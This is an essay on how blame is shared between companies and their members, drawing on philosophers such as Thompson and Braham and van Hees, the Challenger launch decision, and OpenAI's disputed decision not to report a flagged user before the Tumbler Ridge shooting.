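The company's conduct can still reduce the manager's blame, which may be why the mistake is so common. If the executives had falsely told him that the police already knew about the man, he would deserve much less blame and they would deserve more. The lie would cause both changes, without transferring any blame from him to them. If the manager had proposed the rule himself, he would deserve more blame than if he had inherited it, and the executives would deserve no less for adopting it.

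### Two levels of responsibility

The philosopher Tracy Isaacs argues in *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011) that a company can be responsible for what it does as a company, and that its members are separately responsible for their own parts in it. Blaming the company for the rule therefore doesn't settle how much blame the manager deserves for obeying it, or whether the company's cleaners deserve any. Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), also thinks that organisations themselves can be blameworthy. She regards members as literally parts of an organisation, and she asks how they should share the burden of putting its wrongs right. Velasquez would deny that the company itself can be responsible, but he could accept nearly everything either philosopher says about individuals.

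Constantinescu and Kaptein (2014), in *Mutually Enhancing Responsibility*, go further and argue that a firm's responsibility and its members' responsibility can increase each other. They imagine an aircraft-maintenance company whose written procedures tell mechanics to replace any worn part at once, but everyone knows the company wants the work done quickly and cheaply. Mechanics replace parts late, inspectors let it pass, and nobody gets into trouble until a small part fails and causes an accident. The culture encouraged the mechanic to delay replacements, and each delay helped persuade his colleagues that this was normal. In a second version, the culture encourages more care than the procedures require, so a mechanic replaces a part six months early and saves a plane. Constantinescu and Kaptein say that the company might be 70% responsible for an outcome, one employee 80% and another 40%,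 because the shares need not add up to 100%.

They don't say how to measure these percentages. An employee who is "80% responsible" can't have done 80% of the harm if the company did another 70%, so the figure presumably describes how close he comes to having no excuse. Pressure from above makes the company more blameworthy but may partly excuse the mechanic, especially if he would lose his job for working slowly. A mechanic who cuts the same corners out of laziness has no such excuse, though both do as much to spread the habit.

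Constantinescu and Kaptein limit their theory to firms whose culture differs from their written rules, and to employees who follow the culture. Where culture and rules match, they think a fixed sum is adequate. This concession seems unnecessary. Everyone at the flagged-account company might follow the written rule about dates and places, and the executives could still be fully to blame for writing it, and the manager for obeying it when he could see what would happen.

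### Thompson and the problem of many hands

In a large organisation it may be hard to find anyone who did enough to deserve much blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her.

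Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that whether an outcome can be traced to individuals often depends on how we describe it. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. The size of a person's contribution isn't decisive either. An oil executive may have done less to cause a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, he may count as one of its most important causes.

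Even after all this, Thompson, like Storrs-Fox, thinks some responsibility is left over, because each person's mistakes look small beside the damage. Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) mentions two cases that philosophers have discussed in this way, the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* and the 1979 crash of a sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a bad event doesn't create an amount of responsibility that someone must bear. They are surely right. A camper who drops one cigarette can burn down a forest, and nobody concludes from the size of the fire that someone else must also be to blame. So a mismatch between individuals' small faults and a large harm may be a good reason to investigate the company, but it isn't evidence that the company is at fault.

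Thompson's remedy is to give particular people responsibility for an organisation's design. They would watch for faulty structures and change them or recommend changes. If they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame after the next disaster. They would need to know the organisation well and be independent enough to resist pressure. These requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best tend to have worked there for years and made friends there. Thompson also concedes that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people.

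### Five votes for a release

Suppose an AI developer's release board has five members, and three votes are enough to release a model. Tests have shown that the model will find a stranger's home address for anyone who asks. All five vote to release it, and a stalker uses it to find a woman who had moved to get away from him. No member's vote changed the result, since the release would still have passed four to one if she had voted no. If an act is a cause only when it changes the result, nobody's vote caused the release.

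In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude from such cases that no individual is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They judge causation by the NESS test, under which conduct is a causal factor if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

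The votes of one member, Anna, and any two of her colleagues are enough for the release, but the two colleagues' votes alone are not. The same is true of every other member, so all five votes are causes. Anna could also have voted no. This would not have saved the woman, but Braham and van Hees ask only whether Anna could have made it less likely that her own conduct would contribute. A vote against a release can't contribute to it. All five members are therefore responsible.

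Thompson reaches a similar result by examining the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Anna can point to Ben, who can then point back to her. If the excuse clears one of them, it clears everyone involved, even though they did it.

In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees discuss "responsibility voids", in which people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Whether the board's vote leaves a void depends on which conditions for blame its members meet.

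| Version of the case | Were the votes causes? | Do the members have an excuse? | Who may be to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a vote that changes the result counts | No | They need none | Nobody on the board |
| Every vote that passes the NESS test counts | Yes | No | All five members |
| The testers had wrongly reported the fault fixed, and the members had good reason to believe them | Yes | Justified ignorance | The testers, if they were careless |
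| Someone had threatened the members' families | Yes | No reasonable alternative | Whoever made the threat |

In the last two versions, the void may be limited to the board, because somebody outside it is responsible. If the testers were careful too, the company may still be to blame for how it checks repairs. A void among individuals is therefore not enough to create a responsibility gap, in which no person or firm is to blame.

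Braham and van Hees once thought that voids were too unlikely in committees to worry about. They don't see a void even when the committee approves what all its members oppose, since the members could have voted tactically. They are more worried about voids among people who have to act separately. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of the two likely places. Neither had an option with better odds, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

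A company could create the same problem with worse results. Suppose two technicians must be in the same control room to shut down a dangerous system, but there are two control rooms and the phones are out. If they guess different rooms, neither is to blame. But someone wrote a shutdown procedure that didn't name a room, and someone decided nobody needed to practise it.

Braham and van Hees also proved that eliminating voids has a price. They show that unless one person can force any outcome, no decision procedure can guarantee both that

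1. somebody is always responsible for every feature of the outcome, and
2. everyone who is responsible for some feature is responsible for the same features.

In one example, a hiring committee is evenly split between Alice, Ben and Charlie until the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Alice and Ben work in the same field, and Ben and Charlie are men. The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie. She is responsible for the committee's hiring someone in that field, because a vote for Charlie would have made this less likely, but she isn't responsible for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the committee's hiring a man, but not for its hiring someone in that field.

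The theorem shows that every procedure without a dictator allows a void or a split of this kind, but not that such cases are common. Braham and van Hees would rather accept split responsibility than voids, though they worry that people will argue about whose part was worse. Companies can't avoid such arguments anyway. The reviewer who left the address out of her summary and the manager who didn't call the police did different things, so it would be strange to blame them for the same thing.

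### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had tried to stop the launch.

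Thiokol's engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints, which stiffen in the cold. According to the Online Ethics Center, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had written to Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, the previous summer. He warned that a shuttle would explode if nobody dealt with the problem. When forecasters predicted record cold, Boisjoly and his colleagues persuaded Lund to recommend against flying, and Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F.

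Officials at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, objected during a teleconference. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund reversed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F.

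The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed. The people who made it didn't know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, the written advice against launching below 53°F, or the engineers' continued opposition after their managers gave way. The Commission thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known everything. It also found that, over a longer period, managers at NASA and Thiokol "first failed to recognize" the flaw in the joints "as a problem, then failed to fix it" and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says the inquiry concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

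The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch expecting to find misconduct, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she describes how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage to the O-rings. When they first saw it, they ran tests and thought they understood the cause. The damage came back on later flights, but a second O-ring always held, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying. Each safe landing made the next damaged seal look less alarming. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

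If she is right, the managers didn't knowingly gamble with seven lives, which is a reason to blame them less than the inquiry's account might suggest. But that doesn't mean they were careful. The seals had been damaged on all four earlier flights with joints colder than 65°F, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Nobody put those figures together that night. The engineers presented evidence of damage on one warm flight as well as one cold one, which made their case look weaker than it was.

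This kind of ignorance is common in organisations and on its own might excuse a good deal, but it doesn't excuse how the managers dealt with the doubt they had. Engineers usually had to show that a flight was safe, but this time the managers were prepared to launch unless the engineers could prove it was unsafe. The engineers, too, had worked for years in the culture that Vaughan describes, and they still saw the danger.

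### Five people and their excuses

A firm's members can have very different excuses for a safety decision, depending on whether they set the policy, overrode a warning, carried out the decision, objected to it or never heard of it.

The NASA managers who approved the waivers set a policy, so they can't defend themselves by saying they never considered a launch at 36°F. Thompson, like many philosophers, asks only whether an executive should have foreseen that kind of mistake, which is likely when a company rewards people for finishing quickly. A policy-maker has a better defence if the evidence supported the policy at the time and he watched for evidence against it.

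Lund overrode a warning, so he knew more than the policy-makers and has less of an excuse. Managers may sometimes overrule engineers, who can be too cautious, but they need an answer to the objection. Lund had found the engineers convincing a few hours earlier. No new test results had arrived since then, but NASA and his own superiors had put pressure on him. Thompson observes that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. That pressure makes Lund's decision easier to understand, and perhaps a little less blameworthy, but it didn't compel him.

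A technician who fuelled the rocket on instructions has a much better excuse. She had no way of judging the O-rings and good reason to think that qualified people had done so. Her orders excuse her mainly because she was reasonably ignorant, so orders are a weaker excuse for somebody who can see the danger. Similarly, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, orders can excuse a soldier accused of war crimes only if he had a legal duty to obey, he didn't know that the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. The manager who obeyed the rule about dates and places had read the frightening file, and he could at least have asked the executives for an exception before he closed it.

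Boisjoly objected, lost the argument and stayed with the company. He had no vote in the final decision, and his objections are a good defence against blame for it. But an objection doesn't remove a person's responsibility for what they do next. If a member of the release board argues against the release for an hour and then votes for it to keep the peace, her vote is as much a cause of the release as the other four votes.

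The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. Their ignorance excuses them unless they chose it or were negligent, so it matters why the warning didn't reach them. Someone at Marshall could have passed it on. But if senior officials ran a system in which a contractor's written warning could fail to reach them, they share the blame for that system, even though they would probably have stopped the launch if they had known. A payroll clerk at Thiokol is not to blame, because the clerk was not responsible for any such system.

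Employees in a large firm can also argue that the matter wasn't their job. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers may see themselves as responsible for the quality and safety of one product and leave its wider effects to managers or legal staff. Ethics advisers may have no real say. A narrow role is a good excuse if someone else has the task and the employee passes on what she knows, but not once she learns that the other person isn't doing it.

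### Objecting, refusing, reporting and resigning

Futility is a poor excuse for taking part in a harmful decision, as the five votes show, but a better one for not protesting, because protest is mostly meant to change the result. Nobody has to risk a career telling an executive something he already knows and has decided to ignore. But people are bad at predicting whether anyone will listen, and speaking up inside a company usually does the employee much less harm than it might prevent. An employee who has relevant knowledge and isn't sure that others have it should therefore normally share it.

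Refusing is harder for an employee than objecting, but unlike objecting, it ends her own contribution. Allan McDonald was Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, he continued to support the advice against launching. He declined to sign the company's recommendation to launch, and a vice-president in Utah signed it. The shuttle flew, but McDonald had not recommended the launch.

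Going outside the company is harder to justify, because the employee may be wrong and may break promises of confidentiality. In a well-known account, the business ethicist Richard De George argues that an employee may go public if the company is about to do serious harm to the public and she has told her superior and then tried every channel inside the company. He argues that she has a *duty* to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that doing so will bring about the necessary change.

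These conditions suit a defective car better than a rocket due to launch the next morning. An engineer who had to exhaust every internal channel the night before *Challenger* launched would have run out of time. When time is short, employees should have to try only the channels that could work in time. The last condition is also rather lenient on employees, because it removes the duty whenever they expect the public not to listen. If many lives are at stake and the evidence is good, a fair chance of preventing the harm seems enough for the duty to apply.

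Reporting afterwards matters too, even though it can't undo the harm. According to Aerossurance, McDonald told the inquiry about the teleconference. Thiokol then demoted him, and restored him after members of Congress protested. The risk of such punishment can reduce an employee's blame for staying silent. A company that punishes people for reporting is also more to blame when employees who saw the punishment stay silent.

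Resigning is the most dramatic of the four but not always the best. When the careful reviewer left the flagged-account company, the calls to the police stopped. An employee who thinks a system is dangerous may do more good by staying. Boisjoly could object on the night of the teleconference only because he still worked there. The usual danger is that she keeps saying "I can do more good from inside" for years without doing any. She should be able to say what she has prevented, or at least tried to prevent. If her own job is to do the harmful thing and the company won't give her another, she has to refuse, even if she loses her job.

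### Objections to punishing firms

If firms and individuals can both be to blame, it seems natural to punish both. Critics object that punishing firms hurts innocent people, as Hasnas argued, and lets the guilty escape.

Part of the answer to Hasnas is a penalty that employees and customers don't pay for. In 1981 the American legal scholar John Coffee proposed an "equity fine", under which a convicted company would issue new shares and give them to a fund for victims of crime. If a company with 90 shares had to issue ten more, its existing owners would keep 90% of it, and it would have as much cash for wages and safety as before. The loss would fall on shareholders, who tend to benefit when a company saves money on safety and nothing goes wrong. This is fairer than making cleaners bear the loss, but not perfectly fair, because some shareholders will have bought their shares after the offence.

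Courts can also order a company to repair the system that failed, which punishes almost no one. Thompson points out that making a company pay compensation doesn't depend on whether it is a moral agent. So many of the measures people want after a disaster don't require deciding whether the company deserves to suffer.

The second objection, which Bhargava and Velasquez take from Velasquez's earlier work, is that the people who carried out the act may never face justice. A related worry is that punishing a company doesn't deter the people inside it. The objection is much stronger as a description of what happens than as an argument against blaming firms in principle. Convicting the company doesn't make the manager innocent, and assuming that it does repeats the lawyers' mistake of treating blame as a fixed sum. In practice, though, prosecutors have limited time, and a company can offer them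 a large settlement that no individual could afford. After the *Challenger* disaster, Morton Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without admitting liability, and prosecutors charged no one.

Investigators can also choose not to blame individuals. The commission that examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 said its aim was not "to assign individual blame" but to give a full account and identify lessons. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson finds the stated reason puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who did what. An inquiry that faults only structures gives later officials little guidance about their own conduct.

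One remedy is to make a company's treatment depend on what it discloses about individuals. In 2015 the US Justice Department announced that a company would get credit for cooperating only if it handed over the relevant facts about the people involved in the misconduct. The policy uses the company's knowledge of its staff, which is usually better than a prosecutor's. But it also gives executives a reason to blame a junior employee, so investigators still have to ask who wrote the rules that employee was following.

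Pettit, on the other side, warns that if companies never had to answer for anything, people could use them to do harm while arranging matters so that no individual was fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who sets up a company for that purpose is responsible for doing so. Their reply deals with deliberate schemers, but not with a company whose harmful structure developed over 30 years, under managers who each made one small, defensible change and then retired. Someone needs a reason to repair that structure, and a penalty on the company gives its present managers one, even if none of them deserves blame for how it began.

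## A case of human discretion at OpenAI: the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, faced almost the same choice as the manager at the flagged-account company. Its software had flagged a user who was writing about gun violence, and OpenAI banned her account but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Victims' families, survivors and the province have since sued. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was at fault, and the two sides still disagreed about who had decided not to tell the police.

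### What OpenAI admits, and what others report or allege

OpenAI described its handling of the account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for a referral. O'Leary also admitted that the user had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote "we" throughout and did not say who made the decision or whether anybody disagreed with it.

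According to the American magazine Mother Jones (2026), the Wall Street Journal found that a group of staff had debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which relies on three unnamed sources and some of the chat history, adds that the banned account had discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall. After the ban, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, told ChatGPT that she had named a famous mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario wasn't real.

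On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Turki's (2026) *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

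In March, the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families sued in federal court in California in April, and thirty more plaintiffs followed on 2 September.

The September complaints make the most specific allegations about June 2025. According to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, they allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but it does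 so "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe this but do not claim to know it first-hand. British Columbia, which sued later that month, alleges only that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI denies the allegations. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department, and he said that political and public-relations factors played no part. In his published remarks, he does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral or whether anyone other than Lehane overruled them. Even if Kwon is right about Lehane, the Wall Street Journal could still be right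 that leaders made the decision.

Since October the court has dealt mainly with what the public may read. OpenAI wanted to keep the chat records sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's three arguments, which concerned the Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. She let the parties black out instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints publicly on 8 December. She had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in a Canadian court.

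### A rule or a licence to choose

The threshold might have required staff to call the police, or only allowed them to. OpenAI's public wording has varied on this. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes a practice under which the company "may contact law enforcement" if reviewers find an imminent threat. Under that wording, staff could choose not to report even an imminent attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, is firmer, stating that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The internal protocol that staff used in June 2025 may have differed from both.

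The choice between "may" and "must" probably didn't matter for this account, though. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for referral, and presumably staff don't refer cases below the threshold. By OpenAI's description, then, the threshold was a rule, though a vague one, and the reviewers had discretion only in Dworkin's weak sense, meaning that they had to use judgement to apply it.

The threshold also has two parts, credibility and imminence, which people in the dispute tend to treat as one. A plan can be credible without being imminent, for instance if a user is serious but wants to wait until next year. According to the complaints, as quoted by WYSO, the investigators found the threat credible, which meets half the threshold. They could have been right about that, and whoever said no could still have been right that the threshold wasn't met.

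If that is what happened, the investigators were asking for an exception, and whoever refused was enforcing the rule. It would be better to criticize the rule itself, since it is hard to see why a company should keep quiet about a credible plan to shoot people in a mall because no date has been set. OpenAI may have had a legal reason for the rule. The American law on stored communications restricts when some online services can hand over users' messages, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death, so a cautious lawyer might have wanted the word "imminent". Corley has now held that OpenAI hasn't shown that the law applies to ChatGPT, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2025.

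### Privacy, false alarms and hindsight

OpenAI has a better case for caution about reporting users to the police than the apology might suggest. O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users, and many of them must write about violence because they write thrillers, are angry, or are frightened of somebody else. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 users a year write about shooting people in enough detail to reach a reviewer, and five of them mean it. Suppose also that OpenAI's criterion for reporting catches four of those five and wrongly flags one in fifty of the others. OpenAI would then report about 1,000 harmless people along with the four dangerous ones, and only about one report in 250 would concern a real attacker.

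The other 249 people have committed no crime, and some of them will find armed officers at the door. Many will be teenagers or mentally ill. People who want to stop having violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to chatbots, which makes nobody safer. And if the police learn that 249 in 250 reports are false alarms, they may read them less carefully.

These drawbacks justify a high threshold, but not ignoring everything below it. Police may know things that a company can't, such as whether there are guns in the house, so even a report based on weak evidence can be useful to them. A company could also ask the police what kind of report they want. OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government direct points of contact with Canadian police, which would make that easier.

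Reporting a user requires different evidence from banning one, though critics may ask why an account dangerous enough to ban was not dangerous enough to report. A user banned for breaking the rules loses access to a chatbot, while being reported can do them much more harm. But banning also has a disadvantage, because the company can lose sight of the person it was worried about. Van Rootselaar came back with another account, and OpenAI says it didn't know about it.

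The plaintiffs benefit from hindsight, because everyone now reads the file knowing about the attack. OpenAI told the court that the account sent more than 10,000 messages and that none mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). If so, the reviewers had no warning about the school. They may have had a warning about a mall, though, and a police visit about the mall might have prevented the attack on the school just as well.

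Both sides also rely on events that came too late to matter to the June decision. OpenAI points out that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes a second Mother Jones investigation, published in November 2026, into gun-related conversations in the months before the attack. Those conversations may be important evidence about how ChatGPT behaves, but they took place after the ban, so they can't show that the reviewers misjudged what they saw.

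No one knows what the police would have done, either. *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, concerned a student who told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and he later killed her. Since that case, California has required psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, also reports OpenAI's argument that this duty doesn't apply to it because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. OpenAI adds that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

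If the court accepts these arguments, OpenAI may owe nothing, but the ruling would not establish whose decision it was to keep quiet. Nor would a criminal case that began in October. Holliday (2026), in *‘I shot them’*, reports that American authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington state in connection with the shooting. If a court convicts him, the attack will have had another cause, but that would not rule out others.

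### If leaders overruled the reviewers

If the Wall Street Journal's report is right, the decision is fairly easy to attribute. People with authority over referrals heard a recommendation, judged it against the company's threshold and rejected it. French would say that OpenAI declined to call the police, because the company's procedure produced the decision for the company's own reason. Velasquez would say that those leaders declined, and that "OpenAI" is shorthand for them. Neither would attribute the decision to the investigators.

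The dispute over Lehane matters less to the question of whose decision this was than the lawyers' heated arguments suggest. The decision was OpenAI's whether Kwon's legal department rejected the recommendation or Lehane's team did so with the authority to decide, because a company can act to protect its reputation as well as its users' privacy. But the reason for the decision affects how much blame OpenAI deserves and whether it has told the truth. Keeping quiet about a possible killer because the news would look bad is much worse than doing so because the threshold wasn't met, which may be a reasonable mistake. It would also mean that OpenAI gave the Canadian government a false reason.

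If someone with no role in referrals had pressured the investigators into their decision in this one case, it would be harder to count the decision as the company's under French's theory, because it would have bypassed the company's procedure. But if the investigators routinely gave in to such people, the practice would be part of how OpenAI made decisions, even if it didn't appear on the organisation chart.

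It also matters how many people wanted a referral. Infobae reports the claim that two employees who reviewed the case recommended one, while WYSO reports the claim that the investigations team did. If two people in a group of twelve wanted to call the police and the other ten didn't, the leaders settled a disagreement among the staff and overruled only the minority. In either case, the employees who objected can defend themselves well by pointing to their objection. They could have phoned the RCMP themselves, but they would have had to pass on a user's private messages against their employer's decision, without being sure that she was dangerous.

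### If the reviewers settled it themselves

Kwon's remarks are also consistent with no executive having looked at the file. He said staff on these teams know they may have to make a decision they will think about "for the rest of their lives", which suggests that they often make such decisions themselves.

Even so, OpenAI could still have had a part in it. According to O'Leary, the company gave its reviewers the task and a standard for doing it, so the case passes the first two parts of the five-question test for measures that rest on discretion. If the reviewers applied the standard conscientiously, the result was the company's. The other three questions are harder to answer because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the reviewers had, whether another group would have reached the same conclusion, or whether anybody checked decisions *not* to refer.

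That last check is easy to neglect because nobody appeals when a company decides not to call the police. Neither the user nor the people she might hurt know that the company considered it. Users can appeal a ban, according to OpenAI, and a novelist who loses her account for writing a murder scene probably will. Unless someone inside the company looks for cases where it should have called the police, it will hear only about the times it was too strict.

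Kwon also said that his teams both "define standards and processes" for reporting users and apply them. If the people who rejected this referral helped write the threshold, they can't say that somebody else wrote the rule, as the obedient manager in the flagged-account company could. The rule would still be the company's, because they would have written it as part of their jobs.

Whoever made the decision, OpenAI knew what the first account contained because its reviewers had read the conversations. We don't need to combine what different employees knew to reach that conclusion. But OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her second account. If OpenAI is right that it discovered that account only after the shooting, it could have known about the account beforehand but didn't.

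### "We would refer the account"

O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police under its revised protocol. The company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests that the old criteria gave those details a lot of weight, much like the executives' rule about dates and places.

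It is also the best evidence OpenAI has offered about whose decision this was. If new criteria are enough to change the result, then the old criteria probably produced it, and a different reviewer in June 2025 would probably have made the same decision. If OpenAI had thought a staff member made a mistake, it would have promised better training instead of changing the rule.

The statement doesn't show that the old rule was unreasonable. Sensible companies revise their rules after a disaster, and American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging defendants from making them. It is also hard to know whether the statement is true. After eight deaths, any protocol that would have missed the killer looks absurd, and nobody who knows about the killings can assess her file as though it were one of thousands. OpenAI could test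 the claim by having reviewers apply the new rule to old flags, including hers, that they don't recognise. If they referred her but also many harmless users, such as people writing thrillers, the new rule would be too broad.

Whether OpenAI applied its revised criteria to accounts it had already banned has had less attention than Lehane. O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting that OpenAI had brought in experts to help refine its criteria "several months ago", so the company seems to have begun loosening them before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by, say, December 2025, somebody could have gone back to the accounts already banned for violence and checked which of them OpenAI would now refer. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone did. If nobody did, that would be a separate omission from the one in June, and whoever ran the protocol would be responsible for it, since the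 original reviewers had finished with the file.

### Altman as a defendant

The plaintiffs have sued Altman as well as OpenAI, but not Lehane. This is a little odd, since one complaint alleges that Lehane or his staff made the decision and that Altman only ratified it. Naming a defendant is not evidence that he did anything. In American law a chief executive isn't liable for his company's wrongs just because he runs it, so the plaintiffs need to show that Altman took part, for example by approving the decision.

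"Ratified" is a strong word for what may have happened, because a person can ratify a decision only if they know the important facts. If Altman had to approve referral decisions, as the complaints also allege, he would have made this one or shared in it. If he heard about the account afterwards and let the decision stand, he would be responsible from then on. That could still be serious, because a failure to call the police continues for as long as somebody could call, and an executive who learned about the file in August 2025 could have called then.

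Altman's apology doesn't show that he knew about the account before February, or that he later approved the decision to stay silent. A chief executive can apologise for what a company failed to do without having known about it at the time. Altman also said he regretted the silence, and people don't normally approve a decision by saying they regret it.

Thompson would also ask whether Altman should have foreseen that a threshold like this one would miss people like Van Rootselaar, which is a different charge and needs other evidence. Altman could be to blame for failing to foresee this even if nobody ever showed him her file, but only if he helped set the threshold or had reason to look at it.

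Suing Altman could therefore help clarify what individuals knew and did. A company can answer every question with "we", as O'Leary did, but Altman would have to say what he knew and when. The Government of British Columbia (2026) said it wanted to hold OpenAI "and its decision-makers accountable", which requires finding out who they were. The decision would still be OpenAI's if Altman approved it, and OpenAI would still have to answer for what its other staff did if he knew nothing.

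### The facts that would settle it

On what OpenAI admits, the decision looks more like the company's than its reviewers'. Several facts could strengthen that conclusion or overturn it.

| Missing fact | More clearly OpenAI's decision if | More clearly particular people's if |
|---|---|---|
| What the protocol said about cases below the threshold | It ruled out a referral | It left the choice to staff |
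| Who had the last word | Someone whose job included referrals | Someone who stepped in without authority |
| Why they said no | The threshold, or another aim of the company's | A private reason |
| What happened to similar accounts | Staff nearly always banned and didn't report | It depended on who read the file |

The chat records that Corley has ordered made public should show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025, and so whether it was fair to doubt that the "credible and imminent" standard was met. They can't show what the reviewers recommended or who answered them, which would be in OpenAI's internal messages. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been asking about the company's policies and practices since February, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order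 for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

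## When an automated pipeline makes the decision

OpenAI says software detected the Tumbler Ridge account and people then decided what to do about it. A company can leave that decision to software too. An automated pipeline is a series of software steps that makes or prepares a decision, with or without a person involved. If no employee reads the file, it makes no sense to ask whether one had enough time or gave way to superiors. But people built the pipeline and switched it on, and how much they decided by doing so depends on how it works.

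### Where the reviewer's discretion goes

If the flagged-account company dismisses its reviewers, the simplest replacement is software that applies a written rule, such as reporting every user who names a date, a place and a weapon. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes this kind of change in the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Computers took over cases that officials used to judge, and discretion moved to the people who designed the systems.

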